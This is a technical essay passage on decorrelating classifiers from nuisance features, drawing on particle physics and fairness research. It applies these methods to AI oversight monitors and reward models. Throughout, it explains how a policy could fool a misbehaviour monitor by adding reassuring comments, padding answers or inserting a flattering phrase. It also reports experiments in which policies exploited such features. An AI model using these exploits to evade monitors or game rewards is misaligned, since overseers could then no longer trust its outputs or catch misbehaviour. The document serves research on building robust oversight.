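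where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the share of signal events that should pass overall and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share that currently pass among the 100 events nearest to $i$ in the chosen feature. The algorithm recalculates $\beta$ for each tree. If too few events pass in some region, events there count for more when the next tree trains. An analyst worried about false bumps can apply the same factor to background events instead.

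The pass rate may be uniform at one threshold and uneven at another, so uBoost trains about 100 separate series of trees, one for each target pass rate. An event's final score is the fraction of these series that accept it. Training took 125 times as long as ordinary boosting (minutes instead of seconds for 50,000 simulated events), and scoring slowed from about 20,000 events per second to 250. This is practical with small trees, but doing the same for a monitor built on a language model would mean fine-tuning and running about 100 monitors.

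### Penalising distance correlation

A more direct approach is to calculate how strongly the score depends on the feature and add the result to the training loss. The familiar Pearson correlation is a poor choice because it detects only straight-line relationships. Kasieczka and Shih used *distance correlation*, and called their method DisCo. It starts from the distance covariance of a feature $X$ and a score $Y$,

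$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[ab] + \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab^*],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over three examples drawn independently from the same data. The first two examples differ by $a$ in the feature and by $b$ in the score, and the first and third differ by $b^*$ in the score. The first term is large when examples that differ in the feature also differ in the score. If the feature and score are independent, $\mathbb{E}[ab]$ and $\mathbb{E}[ab^*]$ both equal $\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b]$ and the total is zero, which happens in no other case. Dividing by the spread of each variable gives a number between 0 and 1:

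$$\mathrm{dCorr}^2(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y)}{\mathrm{dCov}(X,X)\,\mathrm{dCov}(Y,Y)}.$$

Take three equally likely cases, in which the feature is −1, 0 and 1 and the score is 1, 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation is exactly 0, because the fall in the score on the left cancels the rise on the right. For the distance covariance, there are nine ordered pairs of cases, including each case paired with itself:

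- The feature distances are 0 in three pairs, 1 in four and 2 in two, which averages 8/9. The score distances are 1 in four pairs and 0 in the rest, which averages 4/9.
- The product of the two distances is 1 in the four pairs that join the middle case to an outer one, and 0 elsewhere. Its average is also 4/9.
- For the last term, each case has an average feature distance to all three cases (1, 2/3 and 1) and an average score distance (1/3, 2/3 and 1/3). The products average 10/27.

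Putting these together,

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2 = \frac{4}{9} + \frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{4}{9} - 2\cdot\frac{10}{27} = \frac{8}{81}.$$

The same calculation gives 40/81 for the feature with itself and 16/81 for the score with itself, so $\mathrm{dCorr}^2 = 8/\sqrt{640} \approx 0.32$.

A penalty on linear correlation would therefore be zero, although the feature determines the score. If the feature were length and the score a reward, a policy that wrote medium-length answers could raise its reward from 0 to 1 by making them shorter or longer. A reward model trained with only a penalty on linear correlation with length could have this flaw.

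DisCo training adds $\lambda\,\mathrm{dCorr}^2$ to the usual classification loss and calculates this term only on the background events in each batch. The calculation compares every pair of events, so its accuracy depends on the batch size. In a batch of $n$ events, the simple estimate has a bias of order $1/n$. Kasieczka and Shih used batches of 2,048, which helped keep training numerically stable. At that size, they found no practical benefit from correcting the bias.

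Distance correlation also works when $X$ is a list of several features, so one penalty could cover length, comments and formatting together. *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation* (Das, Kasieczka and Shih, 2022) used a multi-feature version to choose inputs from more than 7,000 candidates, ranking them by how strongly they related to the true labels or to an existing classifier's scores. Developers could rank features against a monitor's scores in the same way to find which ones to remove.

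### The comparison on simulated W bosons

*Performance of mass-decorrelated jet substructure observables for hadronic two-body decay tagging* (ATLAS collaboration, 2018) compared several methods, including adversarial training and uBoost, on simulated data. Kasieczka and Shih reproduced the study as closely as they could and added planing and DisCo. The task was again to pick out jets from W bosons.

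They used two measures. $R_{50}$ is the background rejection at a threshold that keeps 50% of the signal. If one background jet in nine passes at that threshold, $R_{50}$ is 9. The other measure is the inverse of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the background's mass distribution before selection, $P$, and after it, $Q$. With $M$ as the average of the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum P\log_2\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac12\sum Q\log_2\frac{Q}{M}.$$

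The JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, so a higher 1/JSD means less sculpting. In the earlier example with three equal mass windows, where the classifier passed 3% of the background in the middle window and 1% in the others, 1/JSD is about 19. Even a 1/JSD of 1,000 would allow a pass rate about 17% higher in the middle window than in the other two.

DisCo matched the adversary in this comparison, both for a small network with ready-made inputs and for a larger one that read images of jets. It added one setting, $\lambda$, whereas the adversary needed three training phases with their own learning rates and durations. Planing did about as well as DisCo at the same level of decorrelation, but it has no setting to adjust, so it gives only one working point. Kasieczka and Shih could decorrelate further than planing did by raising $\lambda$, but this let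 more background through.

Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted $H\to b\overline{b}$ decays* (2019) tested adversarial training, reweighting and a threshold that varies with mass, and found that the varying threshold was the most robust and performed best. All these comparisons use simulated jets, and the ranking probably depends on how well the other inputs predict the mass.

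### Flatness penalties and moment decomposition

Another type of penalty compares pass rates directly. Rogozhnikov, Bukva and colleagues (2014), in *New approaches for boosting to uniformity*, divided the feature into bins and used the *flatness* loss

$$L_{\text{flat}} = \sum_b w_b \int \Delta_b(s)^2\, ds.$$

Here $w_b$ is the fraction of examples in bin $b$, $F_b(s)$ is the share of that bin's examples that score below $s$, $F(s)$ is the same share over all bins, and $\Delta_b(s)$ is the gap between $F_b(s)$ and $F(s)$. Since $1-F_b(s)$ is the pass rate at threshold $s$, the loss is zero only if every bin has the same pass rate at every threshold. They rejected a penalty on just the largest gap between $F_b$ and $F$ because it gives no training signal for examples that score above the point where that gap occurs.

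They also tested the methods outside the range of the training data. Their background examples came from a band of masses just below the signal. With ordinary boosting, the background pass rate at the signal's mass was about three times the rate in the band. uBoost reduced this difference but didn't remove it, and they concluded that it can't be trusted outside its training region. The flatness loss gave similar pass rates in both places, though this isn't guaranteed. In a separate test, another of their methods overcompensated and made the pass rate highest where it had been lowest. Similarly, if a developer removes length dependence using answers of 100 to 1,000 words, a policy's 5,000-word answer is outside the tested range.

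Kitouni, Nachman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition*, extended this idea. Their method, MoDe, replaces the overall curve $F(s)$ with a polynomial in the feature,

$$F^{\ell}_m(s) = \sum_{l=0}^{\ell} c_l(s)\,P_l(m),$$

where $P_l$ are the Legendre polynomials, a standard set of building blocks, and $m$ is the feature rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The penalty is then the squared gap between each bin's curve and the polynomial. With $\ell=0$ the score must be independent of the feature. With $\ell=1$ the pass rate may rise or fall in a straight line, and with $\ell=2$ it may follow a parabola. The analyst can also limit the slope or require the curve to keep moving in one direction.

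MoDe weights bins by their width, while the flatness loss weights them by how many examples they contain. Only 10% of the bad transcripts have a comment. If a monitor scores those 0 and the other bad transcripts 1, the flatness loss is $0.1\times0.9^2 + 0.9\times0.1^2 = 0.09$, compared with 0.25 if half had a comment. MoDe with $\ell=0$ and two equally wide bins gives 0.5 in both cases. MoDe's weighting is an advantage for oversight because a policy may learn to produce the rare bad transcripts that have comments.

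Allowing a slope helps physicists, who need only a smooth background. On the W boson data, Kitouni and colleagues fitted the selected background and checked whether the fit produced a false signal. DisCo and MoDe with $\ell=0$ passed this check up to an $R_{50}$ of about 9, which corresponded to a 1/JSD of about 1,000, and decorrelating further brought no benefit. (Their JSD compares selected and rejected events, so it isn't directly comparable to Kasieczka and Shih's.) Allowing a linear or quadratic dependence improved the search's estimated sensitivity by about 5% over the adversary and 10–20% over the other methods.

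That gain doesn't carry over to a policy, because when a reward model's scores rise gently with length, the policy can raise its score by writing more. A developer might still use $\ell=1$ with a strict limit on the slope when length has some real value, but would then have to decide how much exploitation to accept.

### Correcting a finished score

The varying threshold is one of a family of methods that adjust a classifier's output without changing the classifier. The basic version sets a separate threshold at each value of the feature, so that the same share of background passes everywhere. Klein and Golling (2022), in *Decorrelation with Conditional Normalizing Flows*, correct the whole range of scores at once. They use a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns one distribution into another, and train it on background events to map the scores at each mass onto the same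 fixed distribution. In effect, the flow replaces each score with its percentile among background events of the same mass.

This keeps the order of events at any given mass, so the classifier separates signal from background there as well as before. Across all masses, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.84 because mass no longer helps the score separate the two. The method worked best on classifiers already trained with DisCo or MoDe, since a very strong dependence on mass is hard to model accurately with a flow.

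A monitor with this correction would compare a commented transcript with good transcripts that also have comments. If the evidence from the code has the same distribution in both groups of good transcripts, the earlier transcript with suspicious code would get the same percentile with or without a comment, so the policy would gain nothing by adding one. However, the correction needs enough good transcripts of each kind. The example has only 50 good transcripts without a comment, which is too few to locate the top 1% of scores.

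When each event has several scores, such as one for each type of misbehaviour, percentiles no longer give an obvious order to preserve. In *Decorrelation using Optimal Transport*, Algren, Golling and Raine (2023) instead find the map that moves the scores as little as possible while giving them the same distribution at every mass. They get the target distribution by shuffling the masses among the events, which breaks the link between mass and score. Their method left slightly more sculpting than a flow at most thresholds on a single score, but it did better than the flow on three scores at once, especially when the selection was strict.

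### Current practice at CMS

The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions*, describes classifiers for finding heavy particles that decay to pairs of bottom or charm quarks. It developed them for data from 2016 to 2018, and they show a move towards changing the training data:

- DeepAK8-MD, from early in that period, uses an adversary that predicts the mass.
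- DeepDoubleX trains on simulated particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV, reweighted so that the signal has the background's mass distribution.
- ParticleNet-MD also trains on simulated particles of varying mass, and reweights both classes to be flat in mass and in transverse momentum.

ParticleNet-MD performed best of the three and DeepAK8-MD performed worst. CMS attributes the improvement to better network architectures, so the comparison doesn't show that reweighting works better than an adversary.

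Generating signal at many masses does more than planing alone, because the classifier trains on varied examples, whereas reweighting could only give more weight to a few rare ones. Developers could do something similar by having a model add comments to bad transcripts and remove comments from good ones, provided the edits change nothing else. CMS also measures how often its classifiers accept similar jets in real data, because simulation can give the wrong efficiency. A monitor trained on staged misbehaviour would need a similar check.

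### What the methods need from an oversight setting

| Method | When it needs the feature | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planing | Training | Labels for both classes, and examples of each class at every feature value |
| uBoost | Training | Labels, about 100 neighbours per example, and about 100 classifiers |
| DisCo | Training | Large batches, and labels if the independence is within a class |
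| Flatness and MoDe | Training | Enough examples per bin in each batch, and labels as for DisCo |
| Score correction | Training and use | Many trusted good examples at every feature value |

All of these methods require measuring the feature. Physicists can calculate a jet's mass, and a program can count words or detect comments. Detecting a reassuring tone requires a separate classifier, and the policy can exploit any cases it misses. A score correction also uses the measurement in every verdict after deployment, so the policy can gain by manipulating the measurement.

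Batch size is a bigger obstacle for language models than for jets. Kitouni and colleagues trained MoDe on batches containing 10–20% of their training data. If 5% of transcripts are bad and have a comment, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 of them, but a batch of 32 contains only one or two. When a large batch doesn't fit in memory, developers often process it in pieces and add up the gradients. Computing DisCo separately on each piece would miss every pair of examples split between pieces.

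Accurate labels may be the hardest requirement to meet. A simulation records which jets came from a W boson, but people or other models have to judge whether a transcript contains misbehaviour. If reassuring comments mislead these judges, they will label some bad transcripts as good, and those transcripts will disproportionately contain such comments. Making the score independent of comments within the good class then means matching the pass rates of transcripts with and without comments, even though those with comments have a higher rate of hidden misbehaviour.

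## Which kind of independence to require, and what it costs

Most of these methods can enforce either marginal or conditional independence. For example, a developer can calculate a DisCo penalty over all transcripts, or separately over the good and bad ones. When the feature is correlated with the label, no useful yes-or-no classifier satisfies both conditions. Suppose a monitor flags a share $t$ of bad transcripts and a share $u$ of good ones, whether or not they contain a comment. In a group where a fraction $p$ of transcripts is bad, it flags a share $u + (t-u)p$. If $p$ differs between transcripts with and without a comment, their flag rates also differ unless $t = u$, in which case the flags don't help separate good transcripts from bad ones.

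### The cost of marginal independence

Researchers in algorithmic fairness worked out what marginal independence costs. Their feature is usually a protected attribute such as sex or race, and they call the condition *demographic parity*. Let the *base rate*, the share of transcripts that are truly bad, be $p_0$ without the feature and $p_1$ with it, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the monitor's error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if the verdict is independent of the feature, then $e_0 + e_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1|$. Write $a$ for the share of transcripts flagged, which is the same in both groups:

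1. Within a group, only errors can make the flag rate differ from the base rate, so $e_0 \ge |p_0 - a|$ and $e_1 \ge |p_1 - a|$.
2. Adding these gives $e_0 + e_1 \ge |p_0 - a| + |a - p_1|$.
3. By the triangle inequality, the right-hand side is at least $|p_0 - p_1|$.

Suppose 40% of transcripts with a comment are bad and 60% of those without. A monitor that flags 50% of each group must wrongly flag at least 10% of the commented transcripts and miss bad ones that make up at least 10% of the uncommented transcripts. If it flags 40% of each group, it can be perfect on the commented transcripts but must be wrong on at least 20% of the others. Whenever it flags both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one of them is 10% or more. In the running example of 1,000 transcripts, the base rates are 10% and 90%, so the error rates add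 up to at least 80 points. Because the groups are equally large, at least 40% of all verdicts are wrong, however well the monitor reads code.

Overall accuracy can be high even when a monitor misjudges many transcripts in one group. With base rates of 40% and 60%, if 95% of transcripts have comments, a monitor can make all its errors on the other 5%. It could then misjudge 20% of the uncommented transcripts and still have an overall error rate of 1%. If the two flag rates may differ by $d$, the same proof reduces the bound to $|p_0 - p_1| - d$. The weight $\lambda$ in adversarial training indirectly sets the trade-off between this difference and accuracy.

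Marginal independence doesn't ensure that the monitor works equally well on commented and uncommented transcripts. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Similarly, a monitor could flag the bad transcripts among the uncommented ones and flag commented ones at random at the same rate.

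*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* instead proposes independence conditional on the true label, called *equalized odds*. A perfect monitor satisfies this criterion in this example, even though it flags 40% of one group and 60% of the other.

The drawback of conditional independence is that an imperfect monitor's flags become more reliable in one group than in the other. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 10% of good ones, with or without a comment. In the running example, it flags 40 bad and 45 good transcripts that have comments, so 47% of those flags are correct. It flags 360 bad and 5 good transcripts that don't have comments, so 99% of those flags are correct. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites a proof by Chouldechova that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across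 groups whose base rates differ. Reviewers who see that about half the flags on commented transcripts are false alarms may start dismissing them, and comments would then help bad transcripts pass.

### How the data arose decides which condition applies

A classifier that ignores the feature doesn't always satisfy conditional independence, even though that condition has looked like the better choice so far. Veitch and colleagues worked out which condition follows from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that changing only the feature leaves the score unchanged. They divide the input into a part that the feature doesn't affect, a part that doesn't affect the label, and a part that the feature affects and that also affects the label. A counterfactually invariant classifier can use only the first part, so it satisfies whichever independence condition that part satisfies in the data.

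Which kind of independence to require depends on whether the text determines the label or the reverse, and on why the feature and the label are correlated. Under *confounding*, an unobserved cause influences both. For instance, people who buy books may write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more often. Under *selection*, the feature and the label both influence which cases enter the dataset. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, horror will look like a sign of quality.

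| Direction | Source of the correlation | What an invariant classifier satisfies | Possible oversight data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines text | Confounding or selection | Conditional independence | Transcripts of misbehaviour staged to order |
| Text determines label | Confounding, no selection | Marginal independence | Answers rated by people who read them |
| Text determines label | Selection, no confounding | Conditional independence, if the correlation is purely spurious | Rated answers that a developer then filtered by rating and length |

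"Purely spurious" means that, once the feature is known, the part of the text that the feature doesn't affect contains all the useful information about the label. If confounding and selection are both present and the text determines the label, the theorem guarantees neither condition.

A small example shows why the direction matters. In a set of 100 answers, half are good and half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Raters approve every good answer and every long bad one, so they approve 25 short answers, all good, and 50 long answers, half of them good. A reward model that measures quality perfectly gives long and short answers the same scores overall, so it satisfies marginal independence. But among approved answers it scores the short ones higher on average, so a conditional penalty would push it away from measuring quality.

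Suppose a developer instructs a model to produce 500 good and 500 bad transcripts, and the good ones usually include comments. The uncommented transcripts contain more bad code, so a monitor that reads only the code flags them more often. The monitor therefore fails the marginal test, although it passes the conditional one.

Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model, with a penalty based on the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a statistic that measures the distance between two distributions. With suitable settings, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

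In one test, the classifier predicted star ratings from product reviews in which the researchers had attached meaningless suffixes to common words. The rating comes before the text, so in theory the conditional penalty should work better. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong penalties reduced accuracy. In another test, the classifier had to predict a product's category while ignoring the review's sentiment. The marginal penalty made its predictions *more* sensitive to swapped adjectives.

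In a third dataset, annotators wrote pairs of sentences to fit a given label, such as "contradiction". Words like "not" are much more common in the contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation that the model classified least accurately, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

### Preference labels and misbehaviour labels

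People who compare two answers read the text before choosing, so preference data fit the second row of the table unless someone has filtered them. Yang and colleagues' stated goal for their reward model is indeed marginal independence between the reward and irrelevant factors such as length. But Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text the feature doesn't affect is also statistically independent of the feature. This assumption could fail for length, because a difficult question may call for an answer that is both longer and more carefully reasoned. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that when the assumption fails, their procedure discards more information than it needs to.

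Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, also derived the marginal condition for reward models but tested both the marginal and the conditional penalty. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. They trained a policy against each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, 93% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 answers. The marginal penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional penalty to 20%. Although these are preference data, the researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so the theory of Veitch and colleagues favours the conditional penalty here.

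They also built three sets of reviews in the same way, so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic. On film reviews, the marginal penalty raised average accuracy from about 74% to 88%, while the conditional penalty lowered it to about 59%. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty raised accuracy and the marginal one made little difference. Causal direction can't explain this reversal, so a developer would have to try both penalties.

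For misbehaviour labels, the kind of independence to require depends largely on where the transcripts come from. If a developer instructs a model to sabotage a task and records the result, the label comes before the text, so conditional independence applies. If reviewers label transcripts from ordinary use, the text comes first, which seems to require marginal independence and therefore to rule out a perfect monitor.

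Knowing the source of the correlation resolves the conflict. If comments are unrelated to code quality but make reviewers more lenient, the true base rates are equal, and marginal independence removes the reviewers' bias without reducing real accuracy. If careful agents write both better code and more comments, the true base rates differ and the assumption of Veitch and colleagues fails. Conditional independence is then safer because it at least permits the perfect monitor. If both are happening, the developer can't tell from transcript data alone how much each contributes to the correlation, and needs a sample with labels that comments can't have influenced.

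### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

The right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because it constrains the distribution of scores and not the score of each transcript. Veitch and colleagues add that a test of this condition can also miss a dependence on the feature if some of the feature's values never appear in training, or if an unmeasured cause affects both the feature and the text.

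*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that a monitor can satisfy an independence condition and still depend heavily on the feature it was meant to ignore. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to a monitor, transcripts with an even number of lines are flagged only if they have a comment, and those with an odd number only if they don't. If half of each kind of transcript has an even number of lines, the monitor flags 50% with and without comments, yet adding a comment to any transcript reverses the verdict (assuming the line count stays the same). Fawkes and Evans also prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often this can happen, although the flag rate does. If a monitor flags 30% of transcripts with and without a comment, adding or removing the comment could change between 0% and 60% of its verdicts.

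They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only inputs that the feature doesn't affect. If the feature affects every input, the classifier must give every case the same score. This is discouraging for making a classifier invariant to length, which affects most of an answer's text. Language may be one of the exceptions, since people can often shorten an answer without changing its main point.

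Veitch and colleagues regard independence as the closest available substitute when data contain only one version of each case, and their low rate of changed predictions supports using it. But they changed the feature mechanically, whereas a policy would look for the cases where changing it alters the prediction. Training on edited pairs addresses each case directly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score two answers equally when they differ mainly in irrelevant ways, and to respond to differences in qualities such as factual accuracy. This depends on the edits changing only what they are meant to change. Wang and colleagues, whose penalty avoids the need for edited pairs, note that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterfactual of length 50.

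### Features that are partly informative

A longer answer may include a useful extra step, or it may repeat itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes length as a mediator of several mechanisms, and classes a feature as spurious only if it has no bearing on expected quality once the prompt and the other measured features are known. Length often isn't spurious under that definition, even though some of its effect on ratings comes from padding. Preference data alone can't fully separate the effect of padding from the effect of useful content.

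The argument for removing such a feature anyway is that a policy will exploit it. Suppose a code check catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 10% of good ones, with or without comments. On the 1,000 example transcripts, the check alone makes 150 errors. The most accurate monitor that uses both the check and whether a transcript has a comment makes 100, because comments are such strong evidence in these data that they always override the check. But if the policy adds comments to more than one in nine of the uncommented bad transcripts, the code check alone makes fewer errors. Once every bad transcript has a comment, the combined monitor catches none of them, while the code check still catches 80%.

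One drawback of removal is that it loses those 50 correct verdicts for as long as outputs are honest. Another is that a counterfactually invariant classifier has to discard evidence that is valid everywhere, as Veitch and colleagues prove. For example, a monitor that checks comments for false descriptions of the code isn't invariant, because deleting a false comment changes the verdict. Yet this dependence does little harm, since it only gives the policy a reason not to write false comments.

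Removing a feature can also cause less obvious problems. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removal can lower accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with every value of the feature, and can make a model more susceptible to other spurious features. The paper's full analysis covers linear models with more parameters than data points, but experiments with neural networks on toxic comments and photographs of faces gave similar results. Some reward models also now penalise length after a correction.

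How much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring a feature depends on what it can measure directly. If a reward model could judge every step of an answer, length would add little information. A weak reward model gains more from length on honest answers, but it is also less able to recognise padding. The argument for removing the feature is therefore usually stronger when the classifier supplies a training signal, but keeping it may be reasonable if the classifier only ranks outputs from a policy that never trained against it.

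### Giving the classifier the feature

*Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) argues for giving the classifier the nuisance parameter $z$ as an input, the opposite of decorrelation. In its example, signal events cluster around the point $(\cos z, \sin z)$ and background events around the opposite point. The signal at $z + \pi$ therefore has the same distribution as the background at $z$, so a score whose distribution doesn't change with $z$ can't separate signal from background. A classifier trained only at $z = \pi/4$ has an AUROC of 0.978 there but 0.924 at $z = \pi/2$. A classifier that receives the correct $z$ has an AUROC of 0.978 at both values.

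Physicists don't know the true $z$, so they calculate the scores for each candidate value and fit $z$ together with the quantity they want to measure. Duarte and colleagues note that this is inconvenient because analysts can no longer pass on one fixed score per event. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* suggests that fitting may be preferable when good classification relies strongly on the nuisance parameter.

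A developer can usually measure length or detect comments, so supplying the feature is simpler. The danger is that the classifier will treat it as evidence in its own right. For a transcript $x$ with feature value $z$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid x,z)}{P(\text{good}\mid x,z)} = \frac{p(x\mid z,\text{bad})}{p(x\mid z,\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid z)}{P(\text{good}\mid z)}.$$

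The last factor is the base-rate odds, which are 1 to 9 with a comment and 9 to 1 without one. Ordinary training includes this factor, but the score that Ghosh and colleagues use leaves it out and compares signal with background at the same $z$. A developer can also remove this factor by planing, which gives the two classes equal weight at each feature value.

The policy can still exploit the remaining factor. In the earlier example, agents edited test files in 80% of bad transcripts, in 30% of good ones with a comment and in 10% of good ones without. Edited test files therefore multiply the odds of "bad" by 8 without a comment and by only 2.7 with one. This is a correct use of context on honest outputs. But if the monitor flags transcripts only when the odds exceed 4 to 1, it catches 80% of bad transcripts without a comment and none with one. A monitor that ignored comments and flagged every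 transcript with edited test files would catch 80% of bad transcripts in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues describe a way to close such openings after training, by setting a separate threshold for each group and randomising some verdicts where needed. Randomising can weaken the monitor on one group without improving it on the other. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of good transcripts whether or not they contain a comment, but catches 90% of bad transcripts without a comment and only 70% of those with one. To equalise the groups at 70% using only these verdicts, it has to drop 22.5% of its flags on uncommented transcripts at random and flag 2.5% of the uncommented transcripts it had cleared. A policy that already comments everything would still have 70% of its bad transcripts caught, the same as before.

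## Erasing a feature from a model's internal representation

Correcting a score doesn't change the classifier's internal representation. Removing the feature from that representation seems safer, because no later layer could then use it. Gradient reversal is one method that tries to do this, and its best-known failure involved tweets.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used those numbers to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, used them to predict the writer's race, and they used gradient reversal to train the encoder to make the adversary fail. The race labels were automatic guesses based on the writer's location and wording. Each racial group wrote half of the positive tweets and half of the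 negative ones, so random guesses about race would be right 50% of the time.

The adversarial training removed only some of the information about race from the encoder's output. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about what guessing would give. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, to predict race from its output. The attacker had the same architecture and training data as the adversary, but its accuracy was 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%, compared with 64.5% when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. In three other pairings of task and attribute, attackers reached 57.3% to 63.1%, while the adversaries stayed between 50% and 54%.

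### Why the adversary missed it

At each step, the encoder only has to defeat the current adversary. Suppose the encoder records race along one direction in a plane. Along that direction, the two groups' tweets average one unit on opposite sides of the centre, each with a standard deviation of 1. An adversary that measures along the same direction is right 84% of the time, but one that measures at right angles to it is right 50% of the time. If the encoder rotates the direction whenever the adversary's direction nears it, the adversary can stay near 50% throughout training, but an attacker trained after the rotation has stopped gets 84%.

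Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions in which this could happen, but it may not be the whole explanation. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out that the encoder had merely memorised how to hide race in its training examples, because attackers also succeeded on those examples. They found that the tweets attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder may have seen too seldom to learn to disguise.

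Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the main task. When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% after training with the standard adversary and rose to as much as 69.4% with larger ones.

They concluded that developers can't trust the adversary's accuracy during training and need to train a separate attacker afterwards, preferably on unseen data.

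Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a different setting in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. Their network predicted the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary tried to predict each sample's sex, tissue, measuring platform and source dataset. They updated the adversary five times per training step to keep it strong. Its error rose and levelled off, which suggested that the encoder was hiding these attributes. But afterwards a logistic regression, a much simpler model than the adversary, could still recover considerable information about them. More adversarial pressure usually reduced the recoverable information, though not consistently. Too much pressure also made the age predictions less even across tissues, probably because it removed useful biological signal.

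### Projecting the feature out

The moving target disappears if the developer freezes the encoder first and then edits its output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with *iterative nullspace projection*. For a monitor with representation $h$ and a feature such as whether there is a comment, the steps are:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from $h$. Its weights $w$ define a direction.
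2. Remove the part of every $h$ that lies along that direction, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$. The classifier from step 1 now gives the same output for every transcript.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited representations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common value.

One round of training a linear classifier and removing the direction it uses often doesn't erase a feature. Suppose a comment raises each of two numbers in the representation by 2 on average, and that the numbers vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4 among transcripts of the same kind. The best linear classifier gives the first number four times the weight of the second because the first is less noisy. Removing the classifier's direction leaves average differences of −0.35 and 1.41 between transcripts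 with and without the comment, so a second classifier can still detect it. A second round removes these differences, but also all other information in the two numbers.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another non-linear classifier did no better than chance, so the result of such a test depends on which classifier is used. Ten rounds of the method, which learns the directions it removes, reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. A developer who removes one direction that seems to mean "has a comment" may similarly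 leave most of the information in place.

### The smallest edit that defeats linear classifiers

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that repeated rounds are unnecessary. It proved that no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the feature. The usual losses for training classifiers are convex.

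If the group averages are equal, a linear classifier can't beat the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss is at least as large as it would be if every example were replaced by the average of its group. After that replacement all the examples are identical, so the classifier gives the same output for every one.

The edit therefore only has to make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the representation. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, removes the direction in which the group averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. For a feature with two values, this simplifies to

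$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and $\delta$ is the difference between the two group averages. In the example with two numbers, LEACE shifts each transcript along the line on which both numbers change equally, and leaves one of the two dimensions intact.

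When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the representations of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative projection removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left enough information for a linear classifier to predict parts of speech better than by guessing.

Equal averages are a much weaker condition than independence. Suppose a monitor's score is always 0 for transcripts without a comment, and −3 or 3, equally often, for transcripts with one. Both groups average 0, so the score meets the theorem's condition. But a threshold of 2 flags half of the commented transcripts and none of the others, and a classifier that uses the score's absolute value can identify every commented transcript. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block all non-linear classifiers without damaging the representation, unless the process that generated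 the data is known in detail.

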